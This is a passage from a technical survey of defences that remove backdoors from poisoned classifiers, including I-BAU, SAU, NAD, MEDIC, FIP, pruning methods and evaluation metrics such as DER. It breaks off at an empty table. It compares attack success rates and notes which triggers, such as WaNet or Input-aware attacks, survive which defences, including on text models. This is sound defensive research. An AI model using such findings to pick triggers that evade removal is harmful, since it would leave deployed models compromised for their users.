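A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let H = θδ − ½δ², with θ = 2. The worst δ is 2, where the correct gradient with respect to θ is also 2. Suppose the search starts at δ = 0 and takes one ascent step of size 0.5, reaching δ = 1. Simple alternation would use ∂H/∂θ = δ = 1, half the correct value. At this point ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 1, and the formula gives ∂δ/∂θ = −(−1)⁻¹ · 1 = 1. The second term is the product of these, 1, so the total is 2, the gradient at the true maximum.

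The correction is exact here because H is quadratic in δ. In a neural network it is only approximate, because the formula assumes that ∂H/∂δ is zero, but I-BAU needs the second term only when ∂H/∂δ is not zero. Zeng and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough, because optimisation methods that use curvature can work with inexact values of it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix ∂²H/∂δ² has more than nine million entries, so I-BAU uses an iterative solver, normally for five iterations, to avoid building or inverting it.

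### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the hypergradient error that shrinks as the number of inner steps t grows. One part of the bound is proportional to qᵗ. With the best step size, q = (κ − 1) / (κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of H as δ changes. If κ is 100, q is about 0.98, and five steps reduce this part by only about 10%.

The proof assumes that H is strongly convex in δ, but because the inner problem is a maximisation, it actually requires strong concavity, meaning that H has a single peak and curves downwards in every direction. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, because their loss can have many peaks and flat stretches as the input changes. The proof also requires second derivatives that vary smoothly, but the network in the experiments contains max-pooling layers, which switch abruptly from one input value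 to another. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem concerns the accuracy of the gradient and does not guarantee a low ASR.

Two further theorems ask whether a model that resists patterns on the defender's n clean images will also resist them on new ones. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new triggered images is at most

error on the clean set with the trigger + 2 · C_θ · (χ + C) / √n + 3 · √(ln(1/ξ) / 2n)

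The first error also counts images that the model gets right by less than a chosen margin. C_θ limits the size of the weights, and χ limits the size of an image. The clean images must come from the same distribution as the new ones. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, where d is the number of values in an image. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so resistance to a shared pattern should carry over to new images more easily than resistance from ordinary adversarial training. But with 100 images and ξ = 0.05, the last term alone adds 37 percentage points to the bound.

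A deep network is not linear, so the third theorem covers networks with fixed activation functions of limited steepness and weight matrices of limited size. A trained network can meet these conditions, but the bound multiplies the limits of all its layers, so seven layers that can each double the size of their input give a factor of 128. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more clean images improve generalisation, and their measurements support this. After I-BAU, the gap between training and test error on triggered images was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images and 0.35 with 5,000. The bound as printed doesn't support the conclusion, because its constant for the first layer grows with √n, where n is the number of clean images, and cancels the part that should shrink.

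### I-BAU on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a small image classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned, and the defender had 5,000 clean images. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. The Smooth trigger lacks the sharp edges that stand out in an image's frequency spectrum.

| Attack | Poisoned model | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94 / 98.28 | 83.42 / 8.76 | 83.35 / 12.30 |
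| Blended | 84.82 / 99.78 | 83.08 / 33.96 | 82.30 / 12.96 |
| Smooth | 85.34 / 99.24 | 83.72 / 46.88 | 83.46 / 18.30 |
| All-to-all | 86.38 / 85.02 | 85.38 / 82.88 | 80.34 / 10.46 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as I-BAU continues, so Zeng and colleagues reported its ASR at the point where its accuracy had dropped to about that of the most effective competing method. Matching accuracy prevents a method from looking better only because it lost more accuracy. It also means that the 1.59-point loss for BadNets partly reflects where they chose to stop.

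Against BadNets, TABOR, a later method that also reconstructs triggers, did slightly better than I-BAU on both measures, with 83.78% accuracy and an ASR of 8.12%. But I-BAU worked against every attack in the table, while Neural Cleanse worked well only against BadNets. Removing the all-to-all attack lowered accuracy by about six points. I-BAU was also much faster than Neural Cleanse, taking an average of 6.82 seconds to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%, compared with 384.92 seconds.

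They counted an ASR near 10% as a success, because a model that guesses at random gives the target label that often. This is lenient if the test excludes images of the target class. If a classifier with 85% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would give the target label to fewer than 2% of the remaining images.

With fewer clean images, I-BAU still removed the backdoor but lost more accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a watermark trigger on a model that started at 84.92% accuracy and an ASR of 99.96%:

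| Clean images | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.00% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.92%. But the watermark may be an easy case for I-BAU because the attacker computes that trigger by optimisation. In a test with seven triggers, Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU removed optimised triggers more easily than others.

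I-BAU doesn't always succeed in other settings. When Wei and colleagues tested it on Tiny ImageNet, the simplest attack, BadNets, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.31%.

### Separating triggers from other adversarial perturbations

A single shared δ is a poor model of a trigger that differs from image to image. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Wei and colleagues, the Input-aware attack still had an ASR of 63.36% after I-BAU, although Zeng and colleagues had reduced it to 9.58% with their own settings. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) goes back to a separate perturbation for each image. It therefore has to avoid the problem with ordinary adversarial training, where many of the perturbations are unrelated to the backdoor.

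SAU does this by comparing the model under repair with a frozen copy of the poisoned model. Suppose a perturbed picture of a ship fools the model under repair. There are three possibilities:

| Poisoned model | Model under repair | Can the perturbation be a working trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Aeroplane | Yes |
| Ship | Frog | No, because it doesn't fool the poisoned model |
| Aeroplane | Frog | No, because it no longer produces the poisoned model's label |

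If a trigger worked on the poisoned model and still works after repair, both models must give the triggered image the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues call such inputs shared adversarial examples. Their rate is an upper limit on the ASR if the trigger worked on the poisoned model and lies within the allowed perturbations. This limit is tighter than the rate of all adversarial examples, so a defender can minimize it with less damage to clean accuracy.

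For each clean image, SAU looks for a perturbation ε that maximises

0.01 · (average true-label loss of the two models) − (difference between their predictions)

The first part favours perturbations that fool both models, and the second favours ones that make them agree. The second part measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with their average. The search takes five gradient steps and can change each pixel value by at most 0.2.

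If the poisoned model gives the perturbed image a wrong label t, SAU adds −ln(1 − p_t) to the clean loss, where p_t is the probability that the model under repair assigns to t. SAU then takes a gradient descent step on the weights and searches for a new perturbation.

This forgetting term is easier to control than gradient ascent. Its derivative with respect to the logit of t is p_t, so the gradient is largest while the backdoor is intact and shrinks as p_t falls. The term also has a lower limit of zero. But, like ascent, it raises the logits of the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities. For the triggered ship with probabilities of 0.98 for aeroplane, 0.015 for frog and 0.005 for ship, a step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the aeroplane logit by 0.98 and raises the frog logit by 0.735 and the ship logit by 0.245, so frog again gains three times as much as the true class.

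SAU can therefore shift a trigger's effect instead of removing it. If the prediction for a triggered ship image changes from "aeroplane" to "frog", the image moves from the first row of the table to the third, which counts as solved under the objective. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the ASR of Blended to 6.14%, but triggered accuracy was only 64.89%, against a clean accuracy of 90.96%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was 0.06% and triggered accuracy was 25.27%, about half the clean accuracy of 50.30%. Shifting might not explain the whole gap, because the Blended trigger may make an image harder for any model to recognise. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, triggered accuracy was 88.81%, almost the same as clean accuracy. SAU also worked well against the Input-aware attack, with an ASR of 1.27% and a triggered accuracy of 88.54%.

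### Triggers outside the search

A min-max method guarantees resistance only to the patterns it searches, and many real triggers don't have the form x + δ with a small δ. Dunnett and colleagues distinguish triggers that add a pattern to the image, triggers that replace pixels, and the warp used by WaNet. A white square that replaces pixels adds a lot to a dark corner and almost nothing to a bright one, so no single δ reproduces it exactly. Input-aware triggers are designed so that a trigger made for one image fails on another.

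The simplest response is to allow larger perturbations. Zeng and colleagues tried several values of the limit C on a dataset of traffic signs, against a watermark with a norm of 8.739. I-BAU worked when C was larger than the watermark's norm, and raising C hardly affected clean accuracy, so they recommend a generous limit. This may not hold for other datasets, because in their other tests accuracy was sensitive to fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but not on the traffic signs.

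They also removed the norm limit and required only that δ stay within the range of pixel values. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, this version of I-BAU lowered the ASR from 99.62% to 10.80% and clean accuracy from 94.36% to 92.86%. I-BAU can therefore work on a trigger that no added pattern reproduces, although the theory gives no reason to expect this.

SAU also removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the warp. Its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, and SAU searches only for changes up to 0.2. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the white square used by BadNets changes any pixel darker than 0.8 by more than 0.2, and SAU still reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet. Perhaps a small perturbation can partly imitate a square but not a strong warp.

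Neural Cleanse, which models triggers as patches, did better than SAU on this attack. It reduced the ASR of WaNet on Tiny ImageNet from 99.49% to 0.23%, with a triggered accuracy of 51.63% and a clean accuracy of 53.33%. Its mask can replace a pixel completely, so it doesn't impose a fixed limit on the size of a change. Some of the success may also come from fine-tuning on clean images, which by itself removed much of the WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10.

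## Constraints that hold clean performance in place

A forgetting term changes weights that usually also help to classify clean images. Most of the methods described so far protect clean performance by including the clean loss in the objective or limiting it. A defender can also keep the network's internal activations close to those of another model, penalise changes to the weights, delete or freeze parts of the network, or remove the part of each gradient step that would harm clean performance.

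### The clean loss when images are few

The clean loss constrains the model's predictions only on the defender's images. Once the model fits those images well, the loss has a small gradient, as in plain fine-tuning, and does little to prevent further changes. With 2,500 images, a change that makes the model worse at recognising ships will usually raise the loss on some of them, but with only ten, the model can memorise them all and lose its ability to classify others.

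*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the sharpness-aware method FT-SAM with one clean image per class. FT-SAM lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 10.46%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.96% to 74.10%. With 500 clean images, clean accuracy was 86.17%. The clean loss takes little compute, but how well it protects clean accuracy depends on the number of clean images.

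### Matching a teacher's attention

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It gets more information from a small clean set than training on labels does, because a teacher can supply thousands of internal values per image instead of a single class. Using it to remove a backdoor is difficult because the defender has no clean teacher.

Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced, makes a teacher from the backdoored model:

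1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images and freeze it as the teacher.
2. Use the original backdoored model as the student.
3. Train the student to minimise clean loss + β · (sum of attention distances over several layers).

A convolutional layer produces one grid of values, called a channel, for each of its filters. NAD adds up the squared values of all channels at each position, which gives a single grid A showing where the layer responds most strongly. The distance between teacher and student at that layer is

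‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

where T stands for the teacher and S for the student. If two channels have values of 3 and 4 at some position, A is 25 there, and it would also be 25 if the values were 5 and 0. The student must therefore look at the same places as the teacher but may use different channels to do so.

Li and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) with 5% of the clean training data against six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. The average attack success rate fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% after plain fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, almost the same as after fine-tuning.

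The student therefore ends up with a much weaker backdoor than a fine-tuned model like its teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that summing over channels sends a gradient to backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a neuron whose activation F is exactly zero, because the derivative of F² is 2F, so NAD can only reach backdoor neurons that respond at least weakly to clean images.

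The teacher's faults limit the method. When the researchers trained for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its partly repaired teacher, so they recommend stopping when validation accuracy no longer improves. They also tried a teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data. It had no backdoor, but its accuracy was only 61.21%, and with this teacher the student's accuracy fell from 85.65% to 74.53%.

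The weight β is also hard to choose. Li and colleagues used a different value for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, since a larger β always weakened the backdoor in their tests. At β = 50,000, the network lost more than half its accuracy. With only 1% of the clean data, NAD left an average attack success rate of 35.93%.

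In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) leaves a non-negligible attack success rate and lowers accuracy. They attribute this to NAD comparing each attention map only with its counterpart in the teacher. Their method also matches the relations between maps, and it reduced the attack success rate by up to 94.85% compared with NAD.

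### Cloning into a new network

A student that starts from the backdoored weights already contains the backdoor. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, instead start with random weights and train a clone on a small clean set. Their objective is

clean loss + λ · (sum over neurons i of w_i · ((original activation − clone's activation) / σ_i)²)

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of neuron i's activation on clean images, and w_i is its importance for the current image.

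The importance weights are necessary because a clone that copies every neuron faithfully will probably copy the backdoor too, as Xu and colleagues point out. *MEDIC* counts a neuron as important only if the image activates it unusually strongly and that activation has a large effect on the classification. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) confirms that backdoors can also be copied in encoders, which are networks that turn images into representations for later tasks. When its method used only the cloning loss, without the terms that locate and protect harmless knowledge, the student inherited the backdoor.

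Xu and colleagues use a model with two neurons to explain why cloning can remove a backdoor that fine-tuning keeps. The model classifies an image as positive if

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ > 0

On positive images, z₁ lies between 0.1 and 1 and z₂ between 0 and 0.1. On negative images, both have the opposite sign. The attacker wants positive images classified as negative, and the trigger sets z₂ to a positive constant k. Since z₁ still favours the positive class, the attack works only if w₂ is negative and k is well outside the normal range of z₂.

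With the invented values w₁ = 20, w₂ = −9 and k = 3, a clean positive image scores at least 20 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.1 = 1.1, so the model classifies it correctly. Adding the trigger lowers the score to at most 20 × 1 − 9 × 3 = −7, so the attack always succeeds.

The argument uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), where y is +1 for positive images and −1 for negative ones. In this example, y · score is at least 1.1 for every clean image, so the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves w₂ at −9 and the backdoor intact.

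If training instead starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0, each gradient descent step adds a multiple of y · z₂ to w₂. Since y · z₂ is never negative on a clean image, w₂ can't fall below zero, and a trigger that sets z₂ to 3 can only make a positive image look more positive.

Cloning adds a pull towards the old weights. Xu and colleagues prove that the backdoor stays removed if this pull is weak enough, but their condition depends on some clean images still having a positive hinge loss. In the numerical example, w₁ = 20 and w₂ = −9 make both the hinge loss and the difference in scores zero. A clone that matched the full score would therefore recover the backdoor, though slowly, because z₂ is small on clean images. The importance weights prevent this because they are close to 1 for z₁ and close to 0 for z₂, so the clone copies only z₁'s contribution and nothing pulls w₂ below zero.

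The example assumes the trigger acts through a neuron that matters little for clean images. A real trigger may use the same features as genuine images of the target class, in which case the importance weights can't separate the two. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with a backdoor that used adversarial perturbations and correct labels. With only one of the two importance criteria, the clone kept part of the backdoor.

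Against an attack that trains triggered and clean images to have similar internal activations, *MEDIC* reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.3% to 2.7% with 84.7% clean accuracy, while NAD left an ASR of 74.0% with 85.6% accuracy. Starting from random weights, as *MEDIC* does, is less useful when the backdoor is easy to remove. Against a faint wave pattern added without data augmentation, *MEDIC* left an ASR of 5.1% with 79.5% accuracy, while plain fine-tuning did better on both, with 3.5% and 81.8%. Raising λ increased both clean accuracy and ASR, so the defender still has to choose a balance.

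### Anchoring the weights

A penalty on changes to the weights needs no images at all. The simplest version, an L2 anchor, adds this term to the objective:

μ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and μ sets the strength of the anchor. Its gradient is 2μ(θ − θ₀), so the pull on a weight grows with its distance from its starting value, even after the clean loss has become almost flat.

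An L2 anchor penalizes changes to all weights equally, which can raise the clean loss more than necessary. In the earlier two-weight example, changes a and b raise the clean loss by (4a² + 0.1b²)/2, and removing the trigger requires a + b = 3. The smallest such change in L2 norm is a = b = 1.5, which raises the clean loss by 4.61. The best removal mostly changes the second weight and raises the clean loss by only 0.44. An anchor is most useful when the clean set is too small to identify which weights matter.

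Karim and colleagues weight the penalty by an estimate of each weight's importance to the clean task. The estimate is the weight's Fisher information:

F_i = average over clean images of (derivative of ln p_y with respect to θ_i)²

Here p_y is the probability of the true label. If changing a weight strongly affects this probability, F_i is large. The penalty is

sum over weights of F_i · (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

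The method computes F_i once, at the poisoned weights, and keeps it fixed. If the Fisher values in the two-weight example equalled the curvatures, 4 and 0.1, this penalty would favour the best removal, with a rise of 0.44.

Their method, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), minimises

clean loss + u · (sum of current Fisher values) + (r/2) · Fisher-weighted penalty

The coefficients u and r set the strength of each term. The sum of current Fisher values approximates the sum of the loss's curvatures, which is at least as large as the greatest curvature. Lowering this sum moves the model to a flatter region. Karim and colleagues argue that this removes the backdoor, because they found that backdoored models sit at sharper minima than clean ones.

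The table gives clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, for versions of FIP on CIFAR-10.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 92.96 / 100 | 94.11 / 100 | 92.29 / 98.64 |
| Full FIP | 89.32 / 1.86 | 92.17 / 0.38 | 89.67 / 2.38 |
| Without the Fisher-weighted penalty | 87.28 / 1.50 | 89.36 / 0.52 | 86.75 / 2.06 |
| Without the flatness term | 90.62 / 5.54 | 91.88 / 4.74 | 90.43 / 6.38 |

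Across the eight attacks tested, the penalty preserved between 2.0 and 3.2 points of clean accuracy and changed the ASR by less than 0.4 points. It therefore protects clean accuracy without preserving the backdoor. The flatness term contributes less than expected from the theory because the other two terms already bring the ASR below 7%.

After FIP, the model also classifies most triggered images correctly for some attacks. Its accuracy on triggered images was 86.82% for BadNets, close to the clean accuracy of 89.32%. For SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the image, it was 55.18%, against a clean accuracy of about 87%. Plain fine-tuning had a similar shortfall on SIG, so the pattern may make images harder to recognise. With ten clean images, FIP kept 83.82% accuracy on the BadNets model, almost ten points more than FT-SAM. FIP's penalty may explain this, but Karim and colleagues didn't test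 FIP without it on ten images.

Fisher values measure the importance of each weight separately, so they can miss the damage done by two changes that are harmless individually. They also depend on how well the model fits the clean images. An image whose true label already has a probability of 0.99 contributes very little, so the few images that the model fits poorly can determine which weights seem important.

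An earlier method by Karim and colleagues used Fisher information to change the step instead of the objective. Natural gradient descent updates the weights by

θ := θ − η · F⁻¹ · gradient

where F is the full Fisher matrix, whose diagonal entries are the F_i. If two weights have the same gradient and independent Fisher values of 4 and 0.1, the less important one moves forty times as far. The update also helps the model leave a flat region. If every image gives a weight a gradient of 0.01, its Fisher value is 0.0001, and dividing by it turns 0.01 into 100.

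Inverting F for a whole network would take too much computation, so the method trains a single layer. Ordinary gradient descent on the last layer barely weakened the BadNets backdoor, but the natural-gradient version reduced its ASR to 1.86%.

### An anchor to a poisoned model

TICU, the trigger-invariance method for text classifiers, includes an L2 anchor to the poisoned weights. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* reports that removing this anchor raised the ASR, which the paper calls the label flip rate, from 9.33% to 40.93% for Qwen2 on AG News with a rare-token trigger (BadNet), and from 47.55% to 89.54% for BERT on hate speech with the sentence-structure trigger. Removing the anchor did more harm than removing either of the terms that compare clean and triggered texts.

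This seems to contradict the results of D3 and feature shift tuning, which remove backdoors by moving away from the poisoned weights. The two-weight example shows how both approaches can work. With an anchor alone, the solution is a = b = 0, which leaves the trigger at full strength. Once a forgetting term requires a + b = 3, every acceptable solution removes the trigger, and the anchor only pulls towards the one nearest to the start.

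D3, by Wei and colleagues, has no forgetting term, so it relies on distance to move the weights away from the backdoored model. TICU uses an estimated trigger and compares clean and triggered texts to set the direction of the update, so its anchor can limit changes that aren't needed to remove the backdoor. Robust gradient ascent anchors to a clean base model, so the anchor itself also pulls the model away from the backdoor.

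This explains why TICU's anchor need not preserve the backdoor, but not why the ASR rose so much without the anchor. Training without it may have damaged the model in general. A model that gives every input the same output has no difference to penalise, and only the clean loss discourages this when the anchor is removed. A partly damaged model might often choose the target label whether or not the trigger was present.

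Clean accuracy would help test this explanation, but the published comparison includes only the ASR. The paper also concludes that the anchor prevents trigger shifting, but that can't be inferred from the ASR.

### Choosing which parts can change

The defender can also fix most of the network completely. The fast version of FIP, which produced the results above, splits each layer's weight matrix W into three factors:

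W = U Σ Vᵀ

Fast FIP trains only the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which set how strongly each input direction is connected to its matching output direction. The directions themselves stay frozen. In a layer with 819,200 weights, it trains 256 numbers. Removal took an average of 20.8 seconds instead of 91.7, with similar attack success rate and clean accuracy. TBAR restricts the model further, since it moves all the weights along one fixed line.

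Training only the singular values can change the strength of existing directions but can't create new ones, so this restriction relies on the assumption that such changes are enough to separate the trigger from the clean task. Pruning relies on a stronger assumption, that the backdoor depends on filters or neurons the defender can delete. It multiplies each neuron's output by a mask value m_j, where 1 keeps the neuron and 0 removes it.

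Fine-pruning sets the mask value to 0 for the neurons that are least active on clean images. If one neuron responds only to the white square, deleting it doesn't change the network's output on those images. But the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that fine-pruning can reduce accuracy substantially. It can also miss the backdoor. In NAD's tests, the attack success rate of BadNets was still 99.73% after fine-pruning, while accuracy had fallen from 85.65% to 81.14%. Li and colleagues suspect that the small network's last convolutional layer had too few neurons for the clean task and the backdoor to use separate ones.

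Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang proposed in 2021, looks for sensitive neurons instead of quiet ones. Without the changes it also makes to the neurons' biases, its objective is

minimise over m: α · clean loss with mask m + (1 − α) · largest clean loss with mask m + δ

where each mask value lies between 0 and 1, and each entry of δ is at most ε in size. The inner search slightly strengthens or weakens neurons to make the model misclassify clean images. In a backdoored model, strengthening the right neurons can produce the target label without the trigger. The outer problem reduces the mask values of such neurons while the clean loss protects the others. ANP then deletes the neurons whose mask values fall below a threshold.

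ANP trains only one number per neuron, so it has little freedom to overfit. However, Karim and colleagues note that a threshold that works for one dataset or attack may not work for another. They also report that ANP with ten clean images left an attack success rate of 64.73% and an accuracy of 56.28%. Those figures may belong to another method, because the 500-image figures in the same row match the ones the paper gives elsewhere for I-BAU.

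Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, add a test of whether the mask has found the right parts. Their method, IMS, learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should keep it while removing the clean task. Each channel has two adjustable values between 0 and 1, a and s, which determine both masks:

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

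inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a large k, it acts almost like a switch:

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Clean task only |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Backdoor only |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared |

Shared channels stay in both versions of the network. Without them, every channel would have to belong to one task or the other, and the two masks could leave subnetworks too small to work.

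IMS starts with masks that preserve clean predictions under the mask and destroy them under the inverse mask. It then solves two problems:

1. For each clean image, find a perturbation that changes the original model's prediction and produces the same wrong prediction under the inverse mask. Since the inverse mask has removed the clean-task channels, the perturbation should rely on the backdoor.
2. Adjust a and s so that the masked model ignores these perturbations and still agrees with the original model on clean images, while the inverse mask continues to have the opposite effect.

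Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. Each cell below gives three median scores: the proportional loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR), and the shortfall in recovering the true labels of triggered images. All are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Clean images per class | Fine-pruning | ANP | IMS | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
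| 2 | 3.2 / 29.5 / 66.5 | 0.0 / 51.4 / 65.8 | 17.3 / 5.6 / 38.9 | 19.0 / 4.6 / 55.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 / 6.0 / 56.1 | 0.0 / 25.2 / 58.5 | 9.8 / 4.7 / 28.5 | 3.6 / 4.8 / 33.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 / 12.4 / 36.7 | 0.0 / 16.7 / 56.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 3.3 / 15.5 |

ANP preserves clean accuracy best but often leaves the backdoor working. IMS removes more of the backdoor and recovers true labels better than FT-SAM when images are scarce. The paper calls IMS's loss of accuracy relative to other pruning methods marginal, but with two images per class the median loss is 17.3%, compared with zero for ANP. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM is better on all three measures.

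IMS can leave a backdoor working if the defender masks the wrong parts of the network. Dunnett and colleagues masked individual dimensions of the internal representation in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. This worked for BadNets, with a median ASR below 7%, but left the Input-aware attack with an ASR of 67% to 73%. They suggest that other parts of the transformer may be better targets.

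### Projecting the forgetting gradient

Gradient projection, which UPGP uses, lets every weight move but restricts the direction of each step. It subtracts the part of the forgetting direction d that lies along the clean gradient g_c, which is ((d · g_c) / (g_c · g_c)) g_c, so the clean loss doesn't change to first order. If g_c · d is negative, the forgetting step already lowers the clean loss and needs no projection.

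In the two-weight example, the trigger's margin falls fastest along d = (1, 1), and the clean gradient is (4a, 0.1b). At the poisoned weights, a and b are zero, so the clean gradient is also zero and projection doesn't change the first step. If that step takes the defender to a = b = 0.5, the margin falls from 3 to 2 and the clean loss rises by 0.51.

At that point, g_c = (2, 0.05). The two inner products are d · g_c = 2.05 and g_c · g_c = 4.0025, and their ratio is 0.512. The projected direction is

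(1, 1) − 0.512 · (2, 0.05) = (−0.02, 0.97)

The step now changes almost only the second weight, which matters little to the clean task, and it still reduces the margin. Following this direction until the margin reaches zero gives a = 0.45 and b = 2.55. The clean loss has then risen by 0.73, compared with 4.61 without projection and 0.44 for the best removal. The unprotected first step caused 0.51 of this rise, and curvature, which the projection ignores, caused the other 0.22.

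UPGP greatly reduces ASR on average, so projection is compatible with strong backdoor removal, but this result doesn't show how much clean accuracy the projection itself preserved. In a network with millions of weights, projecting against one average clean gradient blocks only one direction at each step. A small clean set also gives an imprecise estimate of that direction, so a step that doesn't raise the loss on the defender's 100 images can still raise it on others.

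## Measuring the balance between removal and clean accuracy

A repair changes both the ASR and clean accuracy, so anyone who ranks repairs needs an exchange rate between the two. The usual choice is the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu and colleagues used for FT-SAM:

DER = ½ · [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

Both falls are fractions, so a fall of 50 percentage points counts as 0.5. A repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% with no loss of accuracy scores 1.

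Researchers often compute DER from results on BackdoorBench, which supplies code for sixteen attacks and many defences. Its public leaderboard lists results before and after each defence for several datasets, network designs and poisoning rates.

For example, suppose the small CIFAR-10 classifier from the I-BAU experiments starts with a clean accuracy of 84.94% and an ASR of 98.28%. I-BAU's result on BadNets was a clean accuracy of 83.35% and an ASR of 12.30%, so the ASR fell by 0.8598 and clean accuracy by 0.0159. The rating is (0.8598 − 0.0159 + 1) / 2 = 0.92. The table compares this with three bad outcomes.

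| Outcome | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU's repair | 83.35% | 12.30% | 0.92 |
| No action | 84.94% | 98.28% | 0.50 |
| Model guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Model calls every image a frog | 10% | 0% | 0.62 |

The two ruined models score higher than the untouched one. Random guessing gets the same score as a repair that keeps all the clean accuracy but lowers the attack success rate by only 13 points.

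A floor on clean accuracy solves this problem. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the ASR is at most 5% and clean accuracy has fallen by no more than 20 points. The floor in the example would be 64.94%, which excludes both ruined models. I-BAU's repair would also fail, because its ASR is above 5%. An early version of their code for ANP, the adversarial pruning method, reduced some models to 10% accuracy, and these counted as successful removals under a rule based on ASR alone. On BackdoorBench, the floor excluded 48 runs of a single pruning method, RNP.

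Even with a floor, DER weights a point of ASR the same as a point of clean accuracy. A further repair that lowered ASR from 12% to 2% and clean accuracy from 83% to 74% would slightly improve the rating, though few users would want it. DER also omits triggered accuracy, so a repair that makes the trigger cause a different wrong label scores as well as one that removes the trigger's effect.

### One setting or a curve

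Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for a lower ASR, such as the learning rate or the share of filters to prune. If a paper tests only one setting, the method may look better or worse than it would at another. Xu and colleagues tested several settings on eight BadNets models trained on CIFAR-10. The last column averages only the models whose backdoor was gone.

| Method and setting | Backdoors removed | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
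|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, 10% of filters | 3 of 8 | 0.57 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% | 8 of 8 | 1.12 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 8 of 8 | 2.08 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 8 of 8 | 3.43 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 2 of 8 | 1.17 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 8 of 8 | 4.28 |

The curve shows that fine-pruning could remove all eight backdoors with about a quarter of the loss of clean accuracy that fine-tuning causes. Comparing only fine-pruning at 40% with fine-tuning at 0.05 would hide this difference, because the losses at those two settings are about the same. The curve also shows that the 20% setting is close to the point where fine-pruning starts to fail. In a larger set of fourteen models, that setting removed only ten backdoors, while 30% and 40% removed all of them.

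### The same defence on a never-poisoned twin

Fine-tuning a network on a few thousand images, or deleting a third of its filters, could lower any model's clean accuracy, but papers usually attribute the drop to removing the backdoor. TARE measures the harm from the defence itself by applying the same defence to a model that has no backdoor. The name refers to the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scale.

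The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a poisoned model and a never-poisoned twin with the same recipe and random seed.
2. Check that the twin's ASR is below 5%.
3. Apply the same defence, with the same settings and amount of clean data, to both.
4. Record how much clean accuracy each model loses. The twin's loss is the tare.

BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins in most tests had ten poisoned images among 50,000. For Blended, ten poisoned images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, so the Blended twins had only one. Xu and colleagues also bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

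For plain fine-tuning on BadNets, the average clean accuracies over eleven seeds were approximately as follows:

| Model | Before | After | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
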